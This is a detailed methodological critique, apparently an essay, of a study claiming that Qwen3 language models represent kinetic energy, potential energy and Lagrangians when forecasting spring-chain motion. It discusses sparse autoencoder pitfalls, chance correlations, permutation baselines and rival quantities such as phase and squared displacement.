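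Song and colleagues compared these results with the third mass's position x₃, its velocity v₃, and the squares of both. The squares are a useful comparison because v₃² is proportional to the third mass's kinetic energy, while x₃² does not correspond to an energy in the chain.

The position and its square correlated more strongly with the coordinates in failed runs than in valid ones. Their profiles were roughly flat across the blocks, without a peak in the middle. Song and colleagues suggest that the model encodes surface patterns when it fails and physical concepts when it succeeds. They add that the contrast could be specific to forecasts that collapse to a constant, because they did not study other failures, such as oscillations with the wrong timing or amplitude.

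This comparison is also hard to interpret because the model's own forecasts stay in the prompt. After a few steps of a failed run, the prompt shows two masses moving as simulated and a third standing almost still, which no consistent chain would do. An internal signal that accurately followed these digits would drift from the simulated energy, so its correlation with that energy would fall even if the model processed failed and valid runs in the same way. A fairer comparison would record each forecast and then replace it in the prompt with the true third position, so that both groups had accurate prompts.

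The revised version also contains a gradient-based attribution analysis to test whether the model's forecasts depend on the coordinates that correlate with energy.

### Other chains and other models

Forecasts got worse as Song and colleagues increased the number of masses in the chain from two to three and four. The correlation with the Lagrangian peaked in the middle blocks for all three chains but was substantially lower for four masses. Together with the lower values in failed runs, this suggests that accurate forecasts and strong correlations go together. Song and colleagues consider this possible but don't claim to have established it. A third factor, such as the number of vibration patterns, could affect both. A chain of four masses has more of these patterns, so its positions are harder to predict, and its total kinetic and potential energies depend on more separate motions.

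The study also repeated the measurement in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The peak appeared at about the same relative depth in every model, and its height increased with model size. According to the study, this suggests that larger models represent the quantity more clearly.

Part of that increase could come from how the coordinates were selected. The 30 best are the top 2.9% of the 1,024 coordinates in each Qwen3-0.6B vector, but the top 0.6% of the 5,120 in Qwen3-14B. The best coordinates in a larger pool tend to score higher, even when a typical coordinate is no more informative. Taking the same percentage from each model, or sampling 1,024 coordinates from the larger ones, would show how much of the trend remains.

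Other model families did not show the same profile. Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 also process numbers one digit at a time, but their correlations differed from Qwen3's in where they peaked, how high they rose and how they changed from block to block. Song and colleagues mention training differences as a possible reason, including how Google and Mistral trained these models to imitate larger ones. The families also differ in many other respects, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. The peak in the middle blocks is a result about Qwen3 and may not be a general property of language models that forecast motion.

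### Why the revision uses raw coordinates

Song and colleagues give two reasons for moving the SAEs to a supplement. One is that an SAE never reconstructs the residual stream perfectly. A small error often leaves the most likely next word unchanged in ordinary text, but in a numerical forecast it can change a digit and therefore the value.

This is a good reason not to feed rebuilt vectors back into the model. It applies less to correlations, because an experimenter can read an SAE's features without changing what the model does. Reconstruction error then matters only if the missing part of the vector contained information about energy. An SAE can easily lose such information, since training rewards it for rebuilding whatever varies most.

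Their other reason is that information about physics may already be fairly well separated in the raw coordinates. But the residual stream has no preferred axes, so searching coordinates one at a time could miss an energy signal that a linear readout over all of them would find.

The supplement reports 55 SAEs, one for each combination of five history lengths and 11 blocks. Their features produced much the same profiles as the raw coordinates, with no notable advantage. This suggests that the original finding did not depend on the method, but it also weakens the case for a dedicated energy feature. An SAE feature that isolated a single direction for energy should have followed energy more closely than any raw coordinate did, so either the model has no such direction or the SAEs failed to find it.

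Some details of the training make the second possibility plausible. The revised version doesn't mention fixing the length of the decoder directions, the safeguard Cunningham and colleagues used. It also doesn't report how many features were active at a time or how accurately the SAEs rebuilt the vectors, so it is hard to know whether the features were sparse at all.

### How correlated concepts merge

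A well-trained SAE could also fail to separate kinetic from potential energy, because training can favour mixing quantities that vary together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has fewer features than there are concepts in the data, its features mix in parts of correlated concepts that have no feature of their own. Ideally, the SAE would represent some concepts cleanly and ignore the others.

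Their simplest example has two concepts, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length one, and an SAE with a single feature. A is present in 25% of the vectors. B is present in 5%, and only together with A. If the feature points exactly along A, it rebuilds A perfectly but misses B, which gives an average squared error of 0.050. Suppose the feature's direction is instead

0.97A + 0.23B

It now makes a small error when A occurs alone, but its error when both occur is smaller than before. The average error falls to 0.038, so training produces the mixture. In the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data, the share of B was indeed about a quarter of the share of A.

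A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because B never occurs without A and the mixed feature is active no more often than a pure one. When B could also occur alone, a strong penalty prevented the mixing if the correlation was weak enough. When the two concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature for A included a negative component of B, and the penalty again made no difference.

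Kinetic and potential energy are related in this last way, since one falls as the other rises. Suppose a model stored them along two directions, d_T and d_V. For the oscillator with a total energy of 0.5, T = 0.5 − V, so the stored activity is

T·d_T + V·d_V = 0.5·d_T + V·(d_V − d_T)

The first part is constant within a run, and a single feature along d_V − d_T accounts for the rest. This feature becomes more active as V rises and T falls, so it tracks the negative of the Lagrangian. An SAE needs a second feature only to represent differences in total energy between runs, and may not learn one if it has too few features.

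Merging can't fully explain why the Lagrangian ranked highest in the revised version, because Song and colleagues found the same order in raw coordinates, without using an SAE. But merging does make SAE features poorly suited to deciding between T, V and T − V. A feature that correlates with kinetic energy may be a mixture created by the SAE, even if the language model stores kinetic and potential energy separately.

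To detect merging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they also trained the original SAE on the same additional text. If an old feature had absorbed part of a concept that now got its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift along the new one. They subtracted the shift along random directions, so a positive result indicated more mixing than chance would produce. In one case, the SAE gained a feature for web page style sheets, and an existing feature for the more general "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets and other files, lost a part that pointed in the new direction.

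They measured mixing in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. Mixing was by far the worst in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It decreased as the number of features grew but never reached zero. SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind that Song and colleagues used, had less mixing than SAEs with a newer design, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch.

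The SAEs for Qwen3 have 10,240 features, which is in the middle of that range. Qwen3-14B is larger than Gemma-2-2B and presumably represents more concepts, which would make mixing worse. But spring trajectories involve far fewer concepts than web text does, so 10,240 features could be plenty. Song and colleagues could have settled this by training wider SAEs on the same activity and checking whether the energy-correlated features split.

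### How far to trust a feature

Researchers usually train SAEs on hundreds of millions of vectors or more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that data is necessary. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million vectors from three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

Reconstruction was good even with little data. With 5 million vectors, the SAEs were only modestly worse than the reference SAE at preserving the language model's predictions, but most of their features were different from the reference's. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match in the reference SAE when training used 5 million vectors, and 29% did when it used 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues counted two features as a match only if both the patterns that activate them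 and the directions they add to the reconstruction were similar.

In the revised version of the energy study, Song and colleagues do not state how many vectors they used to train the SAEs. One time step of the three-mass prompt takes about 19 tokens. With 512 steps of history and 32 of forecast, all the tokens in the 500 runs would give about five million vectors. With only 32 steps of history, they would give about 0.6 million. Song and colleagues could have simulated more runs for training, and an SAE may need less data for trajectories than for web text because trajectories are so repetitive. But if they used only these 500 runs, training another SAE on new trajectories might well produce different features.

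Even with plenty of data, two SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different features. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantially different features in SAEs trained on the same data. They also cite evidence that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in reproducible parts of the vector space. On that view, the SAEs find the same space in which the activity varies but divide it up differently.

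Such disagreement affects the first version's main result less than it affects claims about individual features. The main result concerns the average behaviour of the best features in each block, which could stay the same in a new SAE even if every individual feature changed. A claim about a particular feature, such as that feature 812 represents kinetic energy, would need evidence that the feature reappears in a retrained SAE.

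A correlation in a trained SAE is also weak evidence of what training contributed. Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random SAEs, including one in which each direction could move only slightly from its random starting point. For SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the design used in the energy study, this version explained as much of the variation in the vectors as a fully trained SAE did. Across several designs, the partly random SAEs also worked about as well as trained ones for editing a chosen fact in the model without disturbing others, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

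The same comparison would be informative for energy. If features with random directions correlated with T and V as strongly as trained ones, the correlations would reflect how widely the trajectory affects the residual stream rather than concepts the SAE had discovered. The raw coordinates are a rough version of this test, because SAE training did not shape them, and they did about as well as the features.

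When all 3,200 directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data were equally common, an SAE that kept a fixed number of features active for each vector (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three. With the mixture of common and rare directions, TopK recovered 43%, far more than the other designs. Almost all the directions that the SAEs recovered were common ones, which would favor energy because it is present at every step of every trajectory. A TopK SAE trained on the activity at the vertical bar would be a more promising way to look for an energy feature than the SAEs in either version.

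Identifying a feature by when it is active also does not show what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined the model's weights to see which output tokens each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma-2 models, only about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of one word. An energy feature might not promote such a group even if the model used it, because the same energy is compatible with many different next digits. Liu and Deng also calculated how features affect the next layer's attention, to detect features that help the model select earlier tokens without favouring any particular output. This calculation would show whether an energy-correlated feature helps the model find earlier moments in the trajectory, such as those when the springs were similarly stretched.

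## Could the correlations arise by chance or from the method?

Song and colleagues plot the 30 highest of 5,120 correlations, and chance alone will push some of those well above zero. Chance correlations tend to be larger when there are fewer independent measurements. For total energy there are 20, one per run, not 640.

### The largest of thousands

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived an approximate ceiling for chance correlations. If p variables have nothing to do with a random quantity that someone measures n times, the highest absolute correlation should stay below about

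√(1 − p^(−2/(n−2)))

Subtracting the mean from a series of measurements and scaling the result to length one gives a point on a sphere. The correlation between two series is the cosine of the angle between their points. With thousands of points on a sphere of few dimensions, a random new point is likely to be close to at least one of them, so its series is likely to have a high correlation with an existing series by chance.

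For p = 5,120, the formula gives √(1 − 0.387) = 0.78 when n = 20 and 0.16 when n = 640. The table also lists typical values for independent, normally distributed coordinates. Song and colleagues do not make these estimates, which are calculated from their sample sizes.

| Independent values | Typical largest correlation | Typical 30th largest | Zhang's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
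| 100 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 640 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The middle row is a rough guide to kinetic energy. As long as the three masses keep their order, the chain's kinetic energy is a constant plus one oscillation for each of its two vibration patterns. Once the frequencies are known, five numbers specify the kinetic energy throughout a run: the constant, and the amplitude and phase of each oscillation. Twenty runs therefore give about 100 independent values. A coordinate that oscillates at the same frequencies for an unrelated reason could reach a correlation of almost 0.4.

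The top row is a worst case because it assumes each coordinate stays constant during a run. If half of a coordinate's variance occurs within runs, a chance correlation of 0.75 with total energy drops to 0.53. If the coordinates changed at random from step to step, the largest chance correlation would be only 0.15. The real coordinates probably change slowly, since after 512 steps of history each new step adds about 0.2% to the prompt.

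Correlations among the coordinates also lower the typical maximum, because two coordinates that move together offer little more than one chance of a match. If the 5,120 coordinates behaved like 100 independent ones, the largest chance correlation with 20 values would typically be 0.58 instead of 0.75. But the reduction can be small even when many variables are related. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) simulated 1,000 variables, first with all independent and then with half correlated at 0.8. The distribution of the largest chance correlation changed little.

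### A baseline that may change too fast

Song and colleagues compare their results with random values, and in the revised version they scale these values to match the total energy. The scale makes no difference, because multiplying a quantity by a positive constant doesn't change its Pearson correlations. How often the random value changes matters much more.

Song and colleagues don't specify in either version of the paper whether their random baseline has one value per run or a new value at every step. With one value per run, the baseline would have 20 independent values, as total energy does, and the comparison would be fair. With a new value at every step, the baseline's correlation could hardly exceed 0.15, while a coordinate unrelated to energy might still reach a correlation of 0.6 with total energy.

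One result in the first version suggests that the random baseline used a new value at every step. Correlations with it fell steadily as the history grew from 64 to 1,024 steps. Sixteen times as many random values should cut chance correlations to about a quarter, whereas one value per run would give no such reduction. The evidence is indirect, though, because each history length also had its own SAE.

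The first version also has more pairs than independent measurements because it reuses energy values. The model read the chain's three positions and three velocities as separate series, and Song and colleagues paired each series with the same energies, which multiplies the number of pairs by six. They call the correlations statistically significant but report no significance test.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian, because these quantities vary within each run and the peak in the middle blocks appeared in Qwen3 models of several sizes. The correlation with total energy most needs a better baseline.

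### Mouse neurons and the price of Bitcoin

Two unrelated series that both change slowly often correlate strongly. The statistician Udny Yule called these "nonsense correlations" in 1926, and neuroscientists also encounter them when they compare brain activity with behaviour.

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) demonstrated the effect with recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. By the usual test, the firing rates of 70.5% of the neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. Under a much stricter threshold that accounts for the number of neurons tested, 34.7% still did. But only 4.9% correlated with a series of random numbers, about as many as expected by chance at a 5% significance level. A comparison with random numbers would therefore have made the Bitcoin result look convincing.

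In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons and an unrelated behaviour, all drifting over 200 trials. The standard test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, also gave false positives. When Harris left out trials at random, the neurons seemed to predict the behaviour in every simulation, because each left-out trial had close neighbours in the data used for the fit. Leaving out blocks of consecutive trials still gave false positives in 54% of simulations for one type of behaviour and 92% for another.

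The same error could affect a readout for energy. If an experimenter fitted it on some time steps of a run and tested it on others, it could succeed by identifying the run instead of measuring energy. The test data should come from runs that were not used for fitting.

### Swapping energies between runs

Harris treats two series as correlated only if the relationship holds across repeated sessions. In the resulting test, session permutation, the experimenter pairs the brain activity from each session with the behaviour from another. The swap breaks any real connection but keeps the slow changes in both series. The original correlation counts as significant only if it exceeds nearly all the correlations from the swapped pairs.

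On Meijer's data, a version of this test that used Bitcoin and Ethereum prices from other dates reduced the share of significant neurons to 5.6%. Shuffling individual time points, a more common method, still left 41.5% significant, because it destroys the slow changes that produce the nonsense correlations. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a recent large study, designs its comparisons around this problem by generating whole artificial sessions for variables that don't depend on the animal's behaviour.

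Harris recommends at least five sessions for session permutation, and the spring study has 20 valid runs. An experimenter could swap the energies between those runs, recalculate all 5,120 correlations, average the top 30, and repeat this a thousand times. Each repetition would select the best coordinates again, so the test would account for that selection and for correlations among the coordinates. It would not require running the language model again.

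Harris considers artificial sessions more reliable when the experimenter generated one of the series at random, as in a simulation. Song and colleagues could therefore simulate new chains and compare their energies with the recorded activity. But they chose the 20 valid runs by how well the model forecast them, so new chains would have to pass the same selection. Swapping energies among the existing runs avoids that extra step.

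Another method, phase randomisation, splits a series into waves of different frequencies and shifts each wave by a random amount. Harris found that it gave too many false positives on drifting signals, partly because it forces the end of a series to join its beginning. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reports a false-positive rate of about 5% for two versions of the method on other simulated neural data, so the method's reliability seems to depend on the signals.

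Phase randomisation doesn't work for total energy, which is constant within a run and so has no waves to shift. In the single oscillator from the first section, it would change the kinetic energy from T = 0.25 − 0.25 cos 4t to 0.25 − 0.25 cos(4t + θ), where θ is a random angle. The average stays the same, so the altered series still contains the differences in energy between runs. Phase randomisation could therefore test whether a coordinate follows the timing of kinetic energy within a run, but not whether the coordinate's correlation with E arose by chance.

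Even a correlation that passes these tests may not identify the quantity a feature represents. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* makes this point about neurons that supposedly represent the value of an action. A permutation test can support the claim that a neuron's activity varies with a quantity, but it is harder to determine what the activity represents.

### Enstrophy in a fluid model

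Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, had trouble isolating a physical quantity in Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts fluid motion. They studied a simulated flow in which neighbouring layers slide past each other and form vortices. They searched the 22,528 features of an SAE trained on the middle of the network for ones that tracked enstrophy, the squared local rotation of the fluid added up over the whole flow.

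At each time step of one simulation, the researchers summed a feature's activation over the flow and compared it with the enstrophy. They used Spearman's coefficient, which correlates ranks rather than the values. The best feature scored 0.85. To set a threshold, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30.

About 10% of the features exceeded that threshold according to the main text, or 6% according to a figure caption. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that a correlation with one physical quantity is not enough to find the features that matter. They also warn that the SAE or their way of ranking features could have introduced false patterns.

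The threshold is probably too low, since it comes from shuffling time points, the method that failed on Meijer's neurons. Enstrophy is also an extreme case of slow change, because in a two-dimensional flow like this one, with no outside force, viscosity can only reduce it. Any feature that declined steadily would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with enstrophy, whatever caused the decline, because both would put the time steps in the same order.

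If a feature only followed a trend shared by all the simulations, its correlation would stay high when the enstrophy curves were swapped between them. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald repeated their ranking across all simulations and found a best correlation of 0.88, but this does not rule out a shared trend, because enstrophy falls in every simulation. They also mapped where in the flow the features were active. Two simulations had strikingly similar maps at an early time step, but the similarity did not last.

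The spring systems are less vulnerable to this problem. Their kinetic and potential energy rise and fall repeatedly, at different times in different runs, so a coordinate that changed steadily with time would not match them well.

### Agreement that follows from E = T + V

In the first version, Song and colleagues give a separate argument against chance. They select the 1% of features with the highest correlations with total energy, E, and test whether the features more correlated with E are also more correlated with T or V. They call the correlation between these two sets of correlations "synchronization strength". In the spring system, it was substantially higher for T and V than for random values. They take this as evidence that the features encode energy and do not match its values by coincidence.

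But some of this agreement follows from the definition of total energy. Because E = T + V, any feature c satisfies

cov(c, E) = cov(c, T) + cov(c, V)

Dividing by the standard deviations gives

r(c, E) = [σ(T)/σ(E)] · r(c, T) + [σ(V)/σ(E)] · r(c, V)

The correlation with E is therefore a weighted sum of the correlations with T and V. The correlation with E has no such connection to the correlation with a random series. For the single oscillator, with energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, both weights are 0.87. A feature that follows V exactly has a correlation of 1 with V and −0.33 with T, so its correlation with E must be 0.87 · (1 − 0.33) = 0.58.

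A simple model shows how much synchronization this can create. Suppose the correlations with T and V are accidental, vary independently from feature to feature, and have the same normal spread and equal weights. Across all features, the synchronization strength is then 0.71 for both T and V. Selecting the top 1% changes the figure:

- If the selection takes only the most positive correlations with E, it drops to 0.30.
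- If it takes the largest absolute values and keeps their signs, it rises to 0.95.

The figure for an unrelated random series would be about zero in both cases. Song and colleagues do not specify how they handled the signs. Either way, accidental correlations could produce synchronization above the random baseline.

The same formula helps explain Song and colleagues' result for the coupled pendulums. With short histories, synchronization with kinetic energy was about as low as with random values, and it rose sharply as the history grew. Song and colleagues point out that potential energy dominates the total in this system, and suggest that this makes kinetic energy hard for the model to represent at first.

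The low starting value could arise without any such difficulty. If V varies ten times as much as T and independently of it, the weights are 0.995 for V and 0.10 for T, so a feature's correlation with E is almost identical to its correlation with V. The later rise needs another explanation, because the weights depend on the physics, not the model. The longer runs may have had a different balance of kinetic and potential energy, or the separately trained SAEs may have learned features whose correlations with T and V were more similar.

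The pendulums' total energy also depends on an arbitrary choice of where height is zero. Lowering that point by h adds g · h · (m₁ + m₂ + m₃) to both the potential energy V and the total energy E, where g is the strength of gravity. The motion stays the same, but the masses differ between runs, so the amount added differs too. A feature's correlation with E can therefore rise or fall with the choice of zero height, even though the model hasn't changed.

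### Valid and failed forecasts

The comparison of valid and failed forecasts does not use the random baseline. But failed forecasts stay in the prompt, so the two groups differ in the model's input as well as its output.

Song and colleagues could use their existing recordings to help separate these effects. At the first forecast step, the prompt contains only true positions in both groups, so a difference in correlations at that step could not come from the model reading its own bad forecasts. If the difference appeared only later, those forecasts would be the likely cause.

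A second check is to compare the gap between the groups across history lengths. If bad forecasts in the prompt cause the gap, it should usually be larger for short histories. By the last of the 32 forecast steps, the model's own output makes up almost half of the third mass's positions in the prompt if the history had 32 steps, but only about 6% if it had 512. The check is imperfect because the model may rely mostly on recent positions.

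The groups may also contain different kinds of motion, because the researchers sorted the runs by outcome and the model may fail more often for certain masses, springs or starting states. Such a difference could change the correlations, since r depends on how widely a quantity varies. If a coordinate equals the potential energy V plus unrelated noise with the same standard deviation as V, its correlation with V is 0.71. In a group of runs where the standard deviation of V is half as large and the noise is unchanged, the correlation is 0.45, even though the model represents potential energy equally well.

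If the third mass's position varied more widely in the failed runs, that could also explain its higher correlations there. Comparing valid and failed runs with similar spreads of energy and position would test this.

### An untrained model as a control

A real correlation can have little to do with what the model learned. The prompts contain different digits, and even a network with random weights responds differently to different digits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. For readouts of internal activity, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of other effects.

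An experimenter could run an untrained copy of Qwen3 on the prompts from the spring study. The copy could not forecast the third mass, but the experimenter could insert the true position at every step and record the activity at the same vertical bars. The copy's highest correlations with T, V and T − V would be a baseline for the trained model. If they were nearly as high and also peaked in the middle blocks, the original correlations would be weak evidence of what Qwen3 had learned.

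## Is the tracked quantity energy or something that moves with it?

If the correlations are not due to chance and an untrained model doesn't reproduce them, then activity in Qwen3 follows something about the motion. That quantity may not be energy, because many other quantities in a vibrating chain rise and fall with energy.

### Three energies, one curve

Total energy E is constant within a run, so the potential energy V = E − T and the Lagrangian T − V = 2T − E are both linear functions of the kinetic energy T. A coordinate that has a correlation of 0.6 with T during a run must therefore have a correlation of −0.6 with V and 0.6 with the Lagrangian. This is true of any system that conserves energy, so even a very long recording of one run can't show which of the three a coordinate follows.

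Pooling runs separates T, V and the Lagrangian only because the runs have different averages. For oscillators with energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the variance in T lies between runs. None of the Lagrangian's variance does, because the Lagrangian is T minus V, and T and V have the same average over a full cycle. Song and colleagues pooled 20 runs, so their ranking of the three quantities depends on the averages those runs happened to have.

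### What a match with the Lagrangian means

A signal for total energy would stay constant within each run, whereas the Lagrangian rises and falls during every run and, in the oscillator, has the same average in each one. The study's strongest correlations are with the Lagrangian, so they are better evidence that the model tracks the timing of the vibration than that it tracks the chain's total energy.

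A signal could match the Lagrangian without combining T and V at all. In the oscillator, the average of V is E/2, and

V − E/2 = −(T − V)/2

A coordinate equal to the spring's current potential energy V minus its average over the history would have a correlation of −1 with the Lagrangian, but an absolute correlation of only 0.82 with V. The Lagrangian would therefore rank first, even though the coordinate depends only on the spring's energy.

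The motion also doesn't single out T − V as the Lagrangian. Ober-Blöbaum and Offen (2021), in *Variational Learning of Euler-Lagrange Dynamics from Data*, point out that any Lagrangian L can be replaced by

sL + dξ(q)/dt

where s is a nonzero constant and ξ is any function of the positions q, and the equations of motion stay the same. Taking s = 1 and ξ = x² in the example oscillator adds 2xv to the Lagrangian. The result oscillates as −0.71 cos(4t − 45°) instead of −0.5 cos 4t, and its correlation with T − V is 0.71. A model that worked out a Lagrangian from positions alone would have no reason to prefer the textbook one. Energy is better defined, since all these Lagrangians give the same energy up to the factor s and a constant. A close match with T − V in particular could come from physics texts, or from a signal that follows the stretch of the springs.

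Even a network built around conserved quantities need not store energy as a separate value. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, Saltzis and Tefas (2026) trained networks to predict a whole stretch of motion from one observed position and momentum. They prove that the prediction error on the training data reaches zero exactly when the network's internal values are constant along each stretch. Many sets of constants meet this condition and give identical predictions. In the trained networks, weighted sums of the internal values recovered an oscillator's starting phase (its initial position within the cycle) with R² above 0.99. To recover its energy, they used polynomials of up to fourth degree. Phase is therefore a serious alternative to energy as the tracked quantity.

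### Simpler quantities with similar correlations

If θ is the phase of the oscillator, so that x is proportional to cos θ, the Lagrangian is −E cos 2θ. The factor cos 2θ contains no information about energy. The table shows how strongly simple signals would correlate with each energy, for oscillators with the same mass and stiffness and with energies spread evenly between 0 and 1. The values are absolute correlations that were calculated, not measured in Qwen3.

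| Signal | With T − V | With T | With V | With E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase at twice the frequency, cos 2θ | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Distance from the midpoint, \|x\| | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Squared displacement, x² | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Amplitude of the swing | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Position, x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The phase signal gives the order that Song and colleagues found, with the Lagrangian first and total energy last. It can't explain the correlations with total energy, but those could come from other coordinates that follow the amplitude, because they picked the best 30 coordinates separately for each quantity.

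With a fixed stiffness, x² and V are proportional. If the stiffness varies between runs and is distributed uniformly between 1 and 3, independently of the amplitude, their correlation is still 0.93. For the chain, the corresponding alternative to V is the sum of the squared spring extensions, not weighted by stiffness. Its correlation with V is also 0.93 under the same assumptions, if the two springs stretch independently.

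A network that represents only positions and velocities can easily contain something close to their squares, because its layers apply nonlinear functions to their inputs. Liao and Cao forced a network that predicts the next state to pass its information through just two numbers. A linear readout of energy from those numbers had an R² of about 0.003. The two numbers held the state, and computing energy from the state requires squaring. In a wider layer, the many nonlinear functions of the state could make energy readable even if the network never used it.

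### The comparisons with position and velocity

Song and colleagues also measured correlations with the third mass's position x₃, its velocity v₃ and the squares of both. The correlations with x₃ did not peak in the middle blocks as the correlations with the energies did, so the energy peak is unlikely to come from coordinates that simply encode x₃.

Including x₃² in the comparison may not rule out squared displacement, because the formula for energy uses distance from a resting point, or the stretch of a spring, while x₃ is measured from the origin of the simulation. Suppose the third mass vibrates by 0.1 around a position of 2.1. Over a full cycle, x₃² has a correlation above 0.999 with x₃ and only about 0.01 with the squared distance from 2.1. Testing x₃² would then add almost nothing to testing x₃, and squared displacement from the resting point would remain untested. The comparison would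 be more informative if the masses often passed close to zero.

The squared velocity v₃² has the opposite problem, because it is proportional to one of the three terms in the kinetic energy T. If the three terms varied independently and by equal amounts, a coordinate that followed only v₃² would still have a correlation of 0.58 with T. The comparison is therefore evidence that a coordinate doesn't simply follow v₃² only if its correlation with T or the Lagrangian clearly exceeds its correlation with v₃². None of the four comparisons covers the phase, the amplitude or the squared spring extensions.

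### The missing scale

As explained in the first section, multiplying every mass and stiffness by the same factor changes a system's energy but not its motion. Two systems that differ only by this factor would produce identical prompts and identical activity at every coordinate, so no analysis of the model could recover the difference in energy.

The same ambiguity appears when people try to infer a mechanical system from its motion. The equations in *Inverse problems for Jacobi operators II* (2011) give all the other masses and stiffnesses in a chain once the first mass and first stiffness are known, but of those two numbers, only the ratio k₁/m₁ doesn't depend on the choice of mass unit. When Ober-Blöbaum and Offen learned a Lagrangian from positions, they had to add a condition that sets its scale, because otherwise a constant Lagrangian, which describes no motion, fits any data.

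A model can infer energy from positions only relative to some reference, such as the first mass. This limits the correlation with true energy even if the calculation is perfect. If all the masses and stiffnesses in a run were multiplied by one random factor between 1 and 3, drawn for each run independently of the motion, the correlation with total energy could not exceed 0.87. In the study, the masses and stiffnesses varied separately, so the limit depends on their ranges and on how much can be inferred about them from the frequencies.

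Engineers face a similar problem when they test bridges. They often record vibrations caused by traffic, and because they don't know the forces involved, they can't relate the size of a vibration pattern to the mass of the structure. Lopez Aenlle, Brincker and colleagues analyse a common remedy in *On Exact and Approximated Formulations for Scaling Mode Shapes*, which is to attach known masses to the structure and measure again. The equivalent for a language model would be to state the first mass in the prompt, as 1 kg in one copy and 2 kg in another, and keep the positions the same. A signal for energy in the physical sense should double. If it stays the same, it may still track energy per unit of mass.

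### How the digits treat amplitude

Rescaling can remove more of the information about energy. Dividing all positions by a number a divides the energy they imply by a², so if a differs between runs, it distorts the energies the model could calculate.

The study's rescaling formula should spread the positions over roughly 0.23 to 1, but the masses in the printed example move by only a few hundredths. Using a common scale for the three masses would explain why their values differ, but the lowest position in the run should still be near 0.23. The chain may have drifted, so that the low values occur elsewhere in the run. In that case, even separate scales could produce the printed values. Alternatively, Song and colleagues may have used one fixed scale for all runs, or a different formula.

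The choice matters most for total energy:

- With a fixed scale for all runs, the digits preserve the full amplitude, and only the mass scale is missing.
- With one scale per run, they preserve the size of the vibration relative to the other distances in the chain.
- With a separate scale for each mass, the digits of a single oscillator preserve only its phase and frequency.

A correlation with total energy could remain even in the last case, because stiffer springs vibrate faster and store more energy at a given stretch. If the mass is 1, stiffness is spread evenly between 1 and 3, and squared amplitude is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared frequency alone has a correlation of 0.43 with total energy. The scale factors for the 20 valid runs would show which case applies.

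### A signal recorded before the position

Song and colleagues read the activity just before the third mass's position, so the activity can't depend on that position's digits. But the potential energy they compare it with does depend on the position, because the second spring's extension is the gap between the second and third masses. Only the first spring's energy is already fixed by the prompt. The kinetic energy likewise depends on the third mass's current velocity.

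One explanation is that the model has already predicted where the third mass will be. The energy-correlated activity would then reflect that predicted state, and might be a step in computing the next digits. It can't reflect the exact number the model writes, because the model samples its digits at random, so the same activity can lead to different forecasts.

The feature's activity could also reflect the previous time step. In the example oscillator, the potential energies at neighbouring steps have a correlation of cos 0.4 = 0.92 over a full cycle, so a feature that tracked the previous step's potential energy would match the current value almost as well as one that tracked the current value directly. For the faster vibration in the example chain, the correlation is 0.77.

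An experimenter could correlate the feature activity with V at several time steps. The correlation should peak one step back if the activity reflects positions already in the prompt, and at the current step or later if it reflects a prediction. In failed runs, where the average forecast differs from the true position, activity that reflects a prediction should follow the energy calculated from the forecast.

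### Separating the rivals

Partial correlation measures how strongly a coordinate c and a quantity Q correlate once a rival Z is held fixed:

r(c, Q | Z) = [r(c, Q) − r(c, Z) · r(Q, Z)] / √[(1 − r(c, Z)²)(1 − r(Q, Z)²)]

Suppose potential energy V and squared displacement x² have a correlation of 0.93. If a coordinate has a correlation of 0.60 with V and 0.65 with x², its partial correlation with V, controlling for x², is −0.02, so x² accounts for the whole match. If the two figures are reversed, the partial correlation is 0.31, and the coordinate carries some information about energy that x² lacks. Partial correlation can't separate kinetic energy T, V and the Lagrangian once total energy E is held fixed, because they are then linear functions of one another, as they are within a single run.

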